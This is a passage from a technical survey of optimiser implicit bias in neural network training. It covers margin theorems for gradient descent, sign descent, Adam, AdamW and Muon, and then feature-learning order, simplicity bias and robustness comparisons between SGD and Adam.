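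Adding a term to central flows may not be enough to extend them to training with random batches. Cohen and colleagues point out that such training may have no single smooth path around which the weights oscillate. They suggest a differential equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it could not predict the weights. Fong and Yang also leave random gradients as an open problem.

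## Which solution is chosen when many fit the data

A central flow predicts where an optimiser is throughout a run, whereas theorems about implicit bias predict only where the run ends. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. An early result, Wilson and colleagues' lemma about adaptive methods, concerns squared error, where training can stop at finite weights. Most later theorems concern classification with a loss that no finite weights minimise. For gradient descent, these theorems predict the same solution, but for Adam the predicted solution depends on the stability constant, the learning-rate schedule and the batch size.

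### Separable data and margins

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the label $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ from its sign. Training data are separable if some weights $w$ classify every example correctly. The usual logistic loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u = y\, w \cdot x$ is the score multiplied by the label. This loss is positive for every $u$ and falls toward zero as $u$ grows, so once the weights classify every example correctly, doubling them reduces the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training. Because doubling them changes no prediction, the solution that training determines is the direction of $w$.

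Many directions classify separable data correctly. Theorists compare them by their margin, the smallest score on the right side after fixing the size of the weights:

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|}$$

The best direction depends on how one measures the size of the weights. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The max norm, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest absolute weight. For a weight matrix, the spectral norm is the largest singular value.

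One training example is enough to separate the optimisers. Let $x = (3, 1)$ with label $+1$. The gradient is always a multiple of $(3, 1)$, so gradient descent adds multiples of $(3, 1)$ to the weights, and their direction tends to $(3, 1)$ from any starting point. Sign descent adds the same amount to both weights, so its direction tends to $(1, 1)$. Each method wins by its own measure:

| Direction | Score on $x$ | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin |
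|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | 10 | $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ | $10/3 \approx 3.33$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 | $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ | 4 |

The two classifiers label some new inputs differently. For example, gradient descent's solution gives $(-1, 2)$ a score of $-1$, while sign descent's gives it $+1$. Adam with $\epsilon = 0$ gives this input the same label as sign descent, whatever its $\beta$s and learning rate, for the same reason as in the earlier two-weight problem.

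Each optimiser matches a particular norm because sign descent and gradient descent are both forms of steepest descent, which takes the best step of a given size in some chosen norm. Sign descent changes each weight by at most $\eta$. Among all steps within that limit, it reduces the loss fastest because it moves every weight the full distance. It therefore increases the score as much as possible per unit of max norm, and the margin is the score divided by the norm. Gradient descent does the same for steps of a given Euclidean length.

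### Gradient descent and the Euclidean margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent on any separable dataset converges in direction to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. They start from the fact that, late in training, each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the example's margin. If two examples have $u = 10$ and $u = 12$, the first counts about 7 times as much as the second. Doubling the weights raises these values to 20 and 24, and the first then counts about 55 times as much. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin contribute, so the weights end up as a positive combination of those examples. For a linear classifier, this is the condition for the largest Euclidean margin.

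The theorem holds for finite steps as well as for gradient flow, if the learning rate is below a limit that depends on the data. Oscillation at the edge of stability doesn't affect the final direction, because the curvature of the logistic loss goes to zero as the loss does.

Convergence is very slow, however. After $t$ steps the weights are approximately $\hat w \log t$, where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The error in direction therefore shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the error that remains after 10,000 steps takes about 100 million steps. Soudry and colleagues concluded from this that continuing to train after the training error reaches zero can still improve a classifier.

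The extension to neural networks requires homogeneity. A network $f(x; \theta)$ with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases is homogeneous of degree $L$, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind makes its output eight times as large. The direction of the weights again determines every prediction, and the margin is the smallest correct-side score divided by $\|\theta\|^L$.

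Maximising the margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the right side. For a network this problem can have many local optima, so the theorems guarantee only a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). At a KKT point, the pull toward smaller weights is balanced by a combination of pushes from the training examples with a score of exactly 1. A KKT point resembles a point of zero slope in ordinary minimisation. The best solution is normally a KKT point, but a mediocre local optimum can be one too. In a linear model every KKT point has the maximum margin.

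According to Gronich and Vardi, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that gradient descent on a homogeneous network approaches KKT points for the Euclidean margin, and Tsilivis and others (2025) extended the result to steepest descent in any norm. Sign descent on such a network therefore approaches KKT points for the max-norm margin. Two optimisers could reach different KKT points even if they maximised the same margin, so these theorems narrow down the solution in a deep network but don't identify it.

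### Adam with and without the stability constant

In a 2021 paper, separate from the momentum study discussed earlier, Wang and others proved that a version of Adam without momentum approaches KKT points for the Euclidean margin in homogeneous networks, as gradient descent does. Their proof covers the case where $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. On this account, gradient flow correctly predicts the kind of solution Adam reaches.

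Later theorists objected that $\epsilon$ is usually negligible in practice and set it to zero. Zhang and others (2024) then found that full-batch Adam with a decaying learning rate maximises the max-norm margin on linear models. Gronich and Vardi extended this to smooth homogeneous networks. Their main conditions are that the learning rate decays faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, the direction of the weights converges, and $\beta_1$ does not exceed $\beta_2$. The smoothness requirement excludes ordinary ReLU but allows squared ReLU.

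They also trained two-layer networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, using 2,048 images and a learning rate that decayed as $t^{-0.8}$. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin. Signum reached the largest max-norm margin and Adam the second largest, as one would expect if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign descent. The results were similar with ordinary ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

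The theorems with and without $\epsilon$ describe the same algorithm at different times. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long each description holds for full-batch Adam with a small positive $\epsilon$. While the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, the weights approach the max-norm solution. Once the gradients are smaller than $\epsilon$, the updates resemble those of gradient descent, but the classifier hardly changes at first. By then the weights have grown to a size of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and to change direction they must move about that far again. Gradient descent on separable data moves them only logarithmically with time.

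With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$. The Euclidean margin exceeds that of every max-norm solution only after a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. With a learning rate proportional to $1/t$, the updates take a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ to become gradient-like, and the number needed to exceed that margin is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

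Suppose Adam is run on the one-example problem with both averages switched off, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and weights that start at zero. After about 4,600 steps, the weights are near $(4.6, 4.6)$ and the gradients are about as small as $\epsilon$. The weights then start to turn toward the direction $(3, 1)$. It takes around $10^{22}$ steps for the first weight to become even twice the second, when the loss is about $10^{-28}$. Double-precision arithmetic would round the updates to zero before then.

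Fan and Szepesvári ran experiments on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 inputs, using a learning rate that decayed as $1/\sqrt t$. At $\epsilon = 10^{-11}$, they measured the classifier when the update was already within about 6% of a pure gradient step. The gap between its Euclidean margin and the best possible one was 83% as large as the gap for the best max-norm solution.

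Given these results, the Euclidean limit is a poor guide to Adam, at least in linear models, even though it is mathematically correct for any positive $\epsilon$. A late change in a classifier also does not always reflect a change in which solutions the loss favors. Fan and Szepesvári point out that, depending on the data, the slow turn can improve or worsen performance on new examples long after the training error has reached zero.

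### The learning-rate schedule

The max-norm result for networks requires a learning rate that decays quickly. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), by the same two researchers, studies constant and slowly decaying rates and finds that the resemblance to sign descent can disappear. The paper sets $\epsilon = 0$ and uses a learning rate proportional to $t^\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ is a constant rate and a more negative $\alpha$ means faster decay.

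Adam's average of squared gradients, $v_t$, causes the change. It cannot fall by more than a factor of $\beta_2$ in one step, however fast the gradients vanish. Suppose Adam did behave like sign descent in a network with several layers and a constant learning rate. The weights would grow in proportion to $t$ and the scores in proportion to $t^L$, so the loss and the gradients would fall faster than any exponential. The denominator $\sqrt{v_t}$ could not keep up. It would become much larger than the current gradient, and the steps would shrink. The two effects balance when the loss falls at about the same rate as $\sqrt{v_t}$:

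$$-\log L(\theta_t) \approx \frac{t}{2}\,\log\frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

Here $L(\theta_t)$ is the loss, not the degree. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the loss falls by a factor of $e$ about every 2,000 steps. The learning rate does not appear in the formula.

Counting powers of $t$ then gives the critical schedule:

1. The scores grow in proportion to $t$, because the loss is roughly $e^{-\text{score}}$.
2. The weights therefore grow as $t^{1/L}$, and the steps shrink as $t^{1/L-1}$.
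3. A step is the learning rate times Adam's ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. The ratio therefore shrinks as $t^{-\zeta}$, with $\zeta = \alpha + 1 - 1/L$.
4. The latest squared gradient is then about $t^{-2\zeta}$ times $v_t$.

Unrolling the running average gives

$$\frac{v_t}{\beta_2^{\,t}} = (1-\beta_2)\sum_{s \le t} \frac{g_s^2}{\beta_2^{\,s}}$$

and by step 4 the terms in the sum shrink as $s^{-2\zeta}$. If $2\zeta > 1$, the sum converges to a finite limit $\omega_j$ for each coordinate $j$. After that, all the denominators shrink at the same rate, and the ratios between them stay fixed. The preconditioner has in effect frozen, and gradients from early in training have a permanent say in its shape. The condition $2\zeta > 1$ is the same as $\alpha > 1/L - 1/2$.

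For a three-layer network ($L = 3$), the two critical values of $\alpha$ are $1/3 - 1 = -2/3$ and $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. With a constant learning rate, $\zeta = 2/3$ and the terms of the sum shrink as $s^{-4/3}$, so the sum converges and the preconditioner approaches a fixed value. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, $\zeta = 1/6$ and the terms shrink only as $s^{-1/3}$, so the sum diverges and later gradients keep changing the preconditioner.

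| Schedule | For $L = 3$ | Adam's ratio | Margin that Adam maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < 1/L - 1$ | Decays faster than $t^{-2/3}$ | Tends to 1 where the gradient is not negligible | Max-norm |
| $1/L - 1 \le \alpha \le 1/L - 1/2$ | Between $t^{-2/3}$ and $t^{-1/6}$ | Shrinks when $\alpha > 1/L - 1$ | Max-norm, if the gradient's direction converges and has no zero entries |
| $\alpha > 1/L - 1/2$ | Decays more slowly than $t^{-1/6}$, or is constant | Shrinks | A weighted Euclidean margin that differs from run to run |

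The threshold depends on depth. A constant rate leads to freezing in any network with more than two layers, but in a two-layer network it is exactly at the threshold and belongs in the middle row. A rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ does not lead to freezing at any finite depth.

Once the preconditioner has frozen, Adam behaves like momentum gradient descent with a fixed multiplier for each coordinate. Gronich and Vardi prove that it then approaches KKT points of the problem

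$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac12 \sum_j \sqrt{\omega_j}\;\theta_j^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i; \theta) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Imposing frozen denominators on the one-example problem shows the effect of the weights $\omega_j$. Denominators in the ratio 3 to 1 give the direction $(1, 1)$, as in sign descent, and equal denominators give $(3, 1)$, as in gradient descent. Denominators in the ratio 1 to 2 give $(6, 1)$, which neither method produces.

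The $\omega_j$ depend on early gradients and therefore on the initial weights, and the paper's negative result rests on this dependence. Gronich and Vardi ask whether some function $R(\theta)$, chosen in advance, could describe which solution Adam reaches on every separable dataset, as the squared Euclidean norm does for gradient descent. For deep linear networks with one unit per layer, they prove that when $\alpha > 1/L - 1/2$ the only such functions are constants, which do not distinguish between solutions. For deep linear networks of any width, they prove the same about convex functions, which rules out every squared norm. In the networks with one unit per layer, changing only the initial weights can lead Adam to any direction in a whole region, even on a dataset of just two examples.

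The proof of the negative result does not cover ReLU networks, although the weighted-margin theorem does. The result also does not show that Adam has no implicit bias. Each run has one, but nobody can specify it before seeing the run.

The result means that gradient-flow theory still partly applies, because gradient descent with fixed multipliers is ordinary gradient descent after rescaling each weight, here by $\omega_j^{1/4}$. Late in training at a constant learning rate, a deep homogeneous network under Adam therefore follows gradient-descent theory, but in coordinates whose scales come from Adam's earlier path. A theorem about gradient flow in the original coordinates still gives the wrong margin.

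The experiments support most of this. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 images of digits with full batches, $\epsilon = 0$ and very small initial weights, until the loss reached $10^{-20}$. For schedules from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = -0.5$, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. At $\alpha = -0.7$ it fell much more slowly, also as predicted. The max-norm margin was largest at $\alpha = -0.7$, and it was small and shrinking at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = -0.1$. At $\alpha = -0.3$, where the theory predicts a max-norm bias if an extra condition on the gradient holds, the margin rose steadily for some random seeds but peaked and then declined for others. The bias may appear only very late in training, or the condition may fail.

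A second experiment used biases, ordinary initial weights and runs of up to a million steps. Margins with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\epsilon = 0$ were similar for most of training. Late in training, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ reduced the max-norm margin for the faster-decaying schedules and raised the Euclidean one. The schedules still kept the same order by max-norm margin until the end, which fits Fan and Szepesvári's finding that the earlier bias wears off slowly.

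### Batches of one example

The theorems so far cover training that uses the whole dataset at every step. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) note that SGD on linear models keeps gradient descent's Euclidean bias at any batch size. They show that Adam loses its max-norm bias when each step uses a single example.

One of their datasets has four examples, all with label $+1$: $(1,1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2,-2)$, $(3,3,-3,-3)$ and $(4,-4,4,-4)$. Within each example, every input has the same absolute value, so with a batch of one, the squared gradient is the same in every coordinate. This makes $v$ the same in every coordinate too, so Adam's preconditioner rescales them all equally, and Adam maximises the Euclidean margin.

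With a full batch, the gradients add up before Adam squares them. At zero weights, the four examples sum to $(10, 2, 4, -8)$, so the squared gradients differ by a factor of up to 25 between coordinates. Dividing by the square roots of these values restores the sign-like step, and full-batch Adam maximises the max-norm margin on the same data.

Their proof covers datasets with this equal-size property, a fixed order of examples and learning rates proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $a$ between $2/3$ and 1. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero. For general data, they analyse a simplified version of Adam for $\beta_2$ close to 1. This version divides the full gradient by the square root of the sum of squared per-example gradients, and it maximises a margin whose norm depends on the dataset. In special cases, that norm can be the Euclidean or the max norm. On ten random points in 50 dimensions,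 single-example Adam ended closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam did, but it matched neither the Euclidean nor the max-norm solution.

Unlike Adam, Signum keeps the max-norm bias at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1, as Baek and colleagues prove. Signum averages gradients before taking the sign, which removes most of the difference between batches, whereas Adam squares each batch's gradient before averaging. So Signum can reach a different solution from Adam when batches are small, even though it came close to Adam in Orvieto and Gower's language models.

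### Muon's margin

Muon without momentum is steepest descent in the spectral norm if it orthogonalises each matrix exactly. In an earlier paper, Gronich and Vardi prove that exact Muon with momentum approaches KKT points for a spectral margin, which measures a network's size by the largest spectral norm among its weight matrices. The proof requires conditions similar to those for Adam, including a fast-decaying learning rate.

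They also cover networks that use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The relevant norm is then the larger of the max norm of Adam's weights and the spectral norm of Muon's matrices, where the spectral norm is first multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Practitioners choose this ratio for speed, but it also affects which solution counts as best.

The approximate version of Muon used in practice also has a stability constant, $\epsilon$, usually set to $10^{-7}$. It divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all its entries) plus $\epsilon$, then runs five Newton–Schulz rounds, each of which applies a polynomial to the singular values. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable linear problems this version maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. When the gradient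 is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the singular values after the division are all close to zero, so the five rounds multiply them by the same factor, about 485, and leave the matrix's direction unchanged.

The example uses a two-by-two input matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, and a positive label. The Frobenius solution has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal weights. With $\epsilon = 0$ and the usual five rounds, the weights are proportional to 0.69 and 1.11, so the smaller input gets the larger weight. The polynomial causes this reversal because it is tuned to bring singular values near 1 quickly and does not settle at exactly 1.

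Wu and colleagues also show that Muon regains the spectral bias if the number of rounds grows logarithmically during training. But the objection to the Euclidean limit for Adam also applies to their Frobenius result, because it describes what happens after the gradient has fallen below $\epsilon$. For the logistic loss without momentum, the theorem also requires a learning rate of at most $4\epsilon/(R^2 u)$, where $R$ is the largest Frobenius norm of an example and $u$ is about 485 here. In the two-by-two example this limit is about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, far below any rate that people use. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the result may still hold at ordinary learning rates, though the theorem does not prove it.

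Small batches can also weaken Muon's bias. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) reports that the spectral margin of a two-layer digit classifier collapsed with small batches. Increasing momentum gradually restored the margin, as did a correction that reduced the variance of the gradients.

### Weight decay and the distance to language models

Unlike the weights in the methods above, AdamW's weights cannot grow forever. If Adam's ratio is at most 1 in size, weight decay stops a weight from growing once $\lambda |w| = 1$, so no weight can stay above $1/\lambda$. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li, who proved for smooth losses that AdamW's limit points are KKT points of the loss under a bound on the largest absolute weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, AdamW on the one-example problem ends at $(10, 10)$, again in sign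 descent's direction.

Restoring $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ changes this answer, because the gradients at $(10, 10)$ would be far smaller than $\epsilon$. The updates and the decay instead balance near $(5.5, 2.9)$. Adam without weight decay needed around $10^{22}$ steps to turn the weight vector about that far. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of earlier updates, so AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 gets there within some tens of thousands of steps. In this toy problem, at least, $\epsilon$ has a large effect on the solution even though it is negligible during most of training.

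Most of the margin theorems assume that the training loss goes to zero, but a language model's loss normally cannot. If the same context appears twice in the training text with different next words, no weights can predict both with certainty, and the best possible average loss on the pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The data are then not separable, so nothing drives the weights to grow forever in one direction, and there is no margin to maximise.

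The preconditioner is also unlikely to freeze in that setting, because freezing requires the gradients to vanish. With random batches and a loss well above zero, the gradients keep fluctuating, and $v$ settles near the size of the fluctuations instead of decaying. We therefore can't conclude that language models trained at a nearly constant learning rate have a run-specific margin bias just because they have more than two layers.

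Language-model architectures don't fit the margin theorems either, because biases, normalisation layers and the softmax in attention all break homogeneity, so the direction of the weights no longer determines the predictions. The theorems also assume schedules that run forever, whereas language-model training stops after a planned schedule. They apply more naturally to a classifier trained repeatedly on a small, clean dataset until it makes no errors, and perhaps to fine-tuning of that kind. Even there, convergence is so slow that a finite run may end far from the limit.

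Xie and Li's theorem is closer to how language models are trained, since it includes weight decay and does not need separable data. But it still leaves out $\epsilon$. And if training ends with all weights well inside the bound of $1/\lambda$, the KKT condition requires only that the gradient of the loss be zero, so the theorem does not predict which zero-gradient point AdamW will reach.

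## Which features are learned, and in what order

Real training stops long before the limits that the margin theorems describe, so what a network has learned also depends on which features it learns first. Under gradient flow, a network learns some features far faster than others, and Adam's rescaling removes much of that difference in speed.

### Two errors on a quadratic loss

Let $a$ and $b$ be the errors in two weights, and let the loss be $L = \tfrac12 a^2 + 0.005\,b^2$, so the curvatures are 1 and 0.01. Linear regression with squared error produces such a loss when one input is typically ten times as large as the other, because the curvature in each weight is the average square of its input.

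Suppose both errors start at 1. Under gradient flow they shrink as $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-0.01t}$, so the first halves at time 0.69 and the second at time 69. If training stops at time 10, the first error is nearly zero and the second is still 0.90. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed, so both errors halve at time 0.5 and reach zero at time 1.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the two weights $p = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (a-b)/\sqrt2$. The loss has the same shape as before, but its steep and shallow directions are now diagonal to the weight axes. Gradient flow follows the same path, rotated, and the errors along the steep and shallow directions still halve at times 0.69 and 69.

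Under sign descent, both weights first fall at the same speed, because the slopes of the loss in $p$ and $q$, which are $(a + 0.01b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a - 0.01b)/\sqrt2$, both start positive. This reduces $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. At time 0.70, $a$ reaches $0.01b$ and the slope in $q$ is zero. The weights then zigzag along the line $a = 0.01b$ while $p$ keeps falling, and $b$ begins to shrink.

| Method | Steep error halves | Shallow error halves |
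|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, either set of axes | 0.69 | 69 |
| Sign descent, original axes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign descent, rotated axes | 0.35 | 1.06 |

After the rotation, sign descent learns the steep direction first, as gradient flow does, but the shallow direction takes three times as long as the steep one, rather than the hundred times as long it takes under gradient flow. So the order in which sign descent learns features depends on whether the features line up with individual weights.

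### Stagewise learning in deep linear networks

Gradient flow gives a more precise prediction about order in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function between them. These networks can represent only linear functions, but their training dynamics are nonlinear because the layers multiply one another. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact solution to these dynamics that Saxe and others found in 2013.

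The target is a matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits it into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern, with a strength $s$. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the weights start small, balanced between layers and aligned with the modes. Each mode then evolves separately. In a two-layer network its learned strength is a product $w = uv$, with one factor from each layer. Gradient flow on $\tfrac12(s - uv)^2$ gives

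$$\frac{du}{dt} = (s - w)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = (s - w)\,u$$

and with $u = v$ this becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,(s - w)$$

A mode grows slowly at first because $w$ is small, then exponentially at the rate $2s$, and levels off at $s$. Two modes with strengths 4 and 1 that both start at 0.001 reach half their targets at times 1.04 and 3.45. At time 1.04, the weaker mode is still below 1% of its target.

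The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each one. On a plateau the weights are near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the timing in the limit of small initial weights. If the modes start at order $\rho$, training spends a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$ near each saddle, which grows as $\rho$ shrinks, and then moves to the next saddle in a time of order one.

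Sampling noise does not seem to change this order. Corlouer and colleagues modelled SGD with a stochastic differential equation and trained a six-layer linear network on a target with five singular values. Like gradient descent, SGD learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but it took longer to learn each one. When the labels contain no noise, their equation for each mode also reaches the same endpoint as gradient flow. According to *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019), experiments have found similar dynamics in nonlinear networks trained with SGD. However, even gradient flow does not always follow this order. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes starting weights from which the modes do not emerge one after another.

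Adam's rescaling could matter more than noise does. Under sign descent in the same two-layer problem, $u$ and $v$ both rise at speed 1 however small the slope is, so $w = t^2$ until it reaches $s$. The plateaus disappear, and the mode of strength 1 finishes at time 1, before the mode of strength 4 at time 2. This reverses gradient flow's order. But the calculation gives each mode its own pair of weights. In an ordinary network each mode is spread over many weights, and the rotated quadratic suggests that some of gradient flow's order would return. An experiment with Boolean inputs, described below, gives some evidence about the order under Adam itself.

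### A straight boundary and a bent one

Simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even where others would help. Stagewise learning is a plausible cause, because if an easy feature reduces the loss quickly, little gradient remains for learning a harder one.

Vasudeva and colleagues built a dataset with two informative inputs and three clusters of points to test whether Adam has the same bias. In one version, the negative class is centred at $(-0.375, 0)$ and the positive class has two clusters, at $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The first input alone separates the classes fairly well. The best boundary also uses the second input and is close to the bent line $2x_1 + |x_2| = 0$.

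The model is a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained, so each neuron keeps a fixed positive or negative output weight. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, every neuron turns to point right along the first axis if its output weight is positive and left if it is negative. The network's output then doesn't depend on $x_2$, and its boundary is the straight line $x_1 = 0$. Under sign descent, the neurons with positive output weights turn diagonally, up or down depending on where they started. The network's boundary is then $3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$, which bends in the same direction as the correct boundary but by a slightly different amount.

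The difference comes from a small component of the gradient. A neuron that points right responds to both positive clusters, whose second inputs nearly cancel. For a neuron tilted 10 degrees upward, the second component of the gradient is only about 3% of the first. Gradient flow moves the two weights in that ratio, so the neuron turns toward the first axis, while sign descent moves both weights at the same speed, so the neuron turns toward 45 degrees.

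The straight boundary misclassifies about 0.62% of points from these clusters, and the bent one about 0.07%. Vasudeva and colleagues measured the same difference, 0.55 percentage points, between networks they trained with gradient descent and networks they trained with Adam in this setting.

The proofs assume unlimited data, two inputs and a linear loss that keeps decreasing as outputs grow, and they cover sign descent rather than Adam with its running averages. The sign descent theorem needs some noise in the data, because sign descent can amplify a small gradient component but not one that is exactly zero. Without noise, the second component is zero for many neurons, and the contrast with gradient descent weakens. With the same cluster centres and a very wide network, gradient descent leaves about 15% of the neurons tilted, while sign descent and Adam leave about 30%. Gradient descent and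 Adam then both produce bent boundaries, though Adam's bends more.

Vasudeva and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained on 5,000 samples with cross-entropy loss, though Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 points higher. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was still more bent than SGD's but less bent than with full batches, which fits the earlier result that Adam resembles sign descent less when batches are small.

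The margin theorems would not have predicted this difference, because in a separable version of the data, the straight and bent boundaries each satisfy the KKT conditions for both the Euclidean margin and the max-norm margin.

### Misleading features in larger datasets

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared SGD and Adam on tasks in which an easy feature usually predicts the label but sometimes misleads. For most of these tasks, they grouped the test examples by label and by that feature, and reported accuracy on the group where the network did worst. In Waterbirds, for example, a network that relies on the background will do badly on waterbirds photographed over land.

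| Task | Misleading feature | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Patch colour | Accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Dominoes (car or truck) | Digit above the photograph | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | Background | Worst-group accuracy | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | Worst-group accuracy | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
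| MultiNLI (relation of two sentences) | Negation words | Worst-group accuracy | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |
| Boolean inputs | One input | Test accuracy | 89.6% ± 1.9 | 97.9% ± 0.7 |

Adam scored higher on every task, but some of these results are weak evidence. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are well within the reported spread. For both tasks, Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rates for Adam but took SGD's from earlier work. On the two language tasks, they again tried only one learning rate for SGD. SGD also had a much lower average accuracy over the groups on CivilComments (73.0% against 83.7%), so poor tuning might explain much of the gap there. Poor tuning is a less plausible explanation for the MultiNLI result, because the two averages differ by less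 than two points.

On Dominoes, the SGD and Adam networks both scored far below chance on their worst group, so both were mostly classifying by the digit rather than the vehicle. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, on data where the digit no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The Adam network's earlier layers evidently carried more usable information about the vehicle than the SGD network's did, even though its original last layer used little of it.

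The Boolean task is the best controlled. Each example has 50 inputs that equal $+1$ or $-1$. A complicated function of eight inputs determines the label, and one other input agrees with the label 90% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rates for both optimisers and compared the networks at the same training loss. They then retrained the last layer to recover each feature. The correlation with the true function was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, while for the misleading input it was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. This is close to the test proposed earlier for whether each optimiser needs its own account of feature learning, and the result supports separate accounts. But the size of the effect depends on the initial weights. With three other choices, Adam's advantage in test accuracy was only about two to three percentage points.

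In this task, the training curves show that both optimisers picked up the simple but misleading input early, and that the difference between them appeared later. SGD kept the misleading input while slowly learning part of the true function, whereas Adam largely dropped it as it learned the true function.

Richer features are not always better, and Adam's failure on a problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed is an extreme example. Vasudeva and colleagues also accept that simplicity bias can help on new data that resemble the training data.

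### Robustness to perturbed inputs

If Adam makes networks depend on more features, some of those features may be ones that a user would prefer the network to ignore. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024), in *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, a Vector Institute post about their own paper, compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. The three optimisers gave similar accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers then added random noise to the images, or small changes chosen to cause errors. Averaged over these perturbations, the SGD networks were the most accurate on every dataset, by between 3.5 and 16.4 points over Adam:

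| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how networks treat information they don't need to fit the data. Removing much of the high-frequency detail from the training images hardly changed test accuracy, so a network can fit the data whatever weight it gives that detail. They argue that adaptive methods tend to leave the network more sensitive to it.

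The two-weight problem from the first section shows how this can happen. Its data do not vary along the direction $(1, -2)$. Moving an input along that direction changes the output of Adam's solution, $(5/3, 5/3)$, but not that of gradient flow's, $(2, 1)$. Ma and colleagues find that, in a linear model that fits its data perfectly, the error an adversary can cause is proportional to the squared norm of the weights. The squared norm is 5 for gradient flow and about 5.6 for Adam.

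On all seven datasets, deep networks trained with SGD had the lowest upper bound on how much a change in the input can change the output. But this bound does not track robustness closely. On CIFAR-100 it was only 4% higher for Adam than for SGD, yet their accuracy differed by more than ten points.

These findings are consistent with the ones on misleading features. An optimiser that makes a network rely on more of the input will help when the easiest feature is misleading and hurt when someone corrupts the additional features. Both comparisons are also evidence against the view that gradient flow is good enough, since networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test images behaved differently on altered ones.

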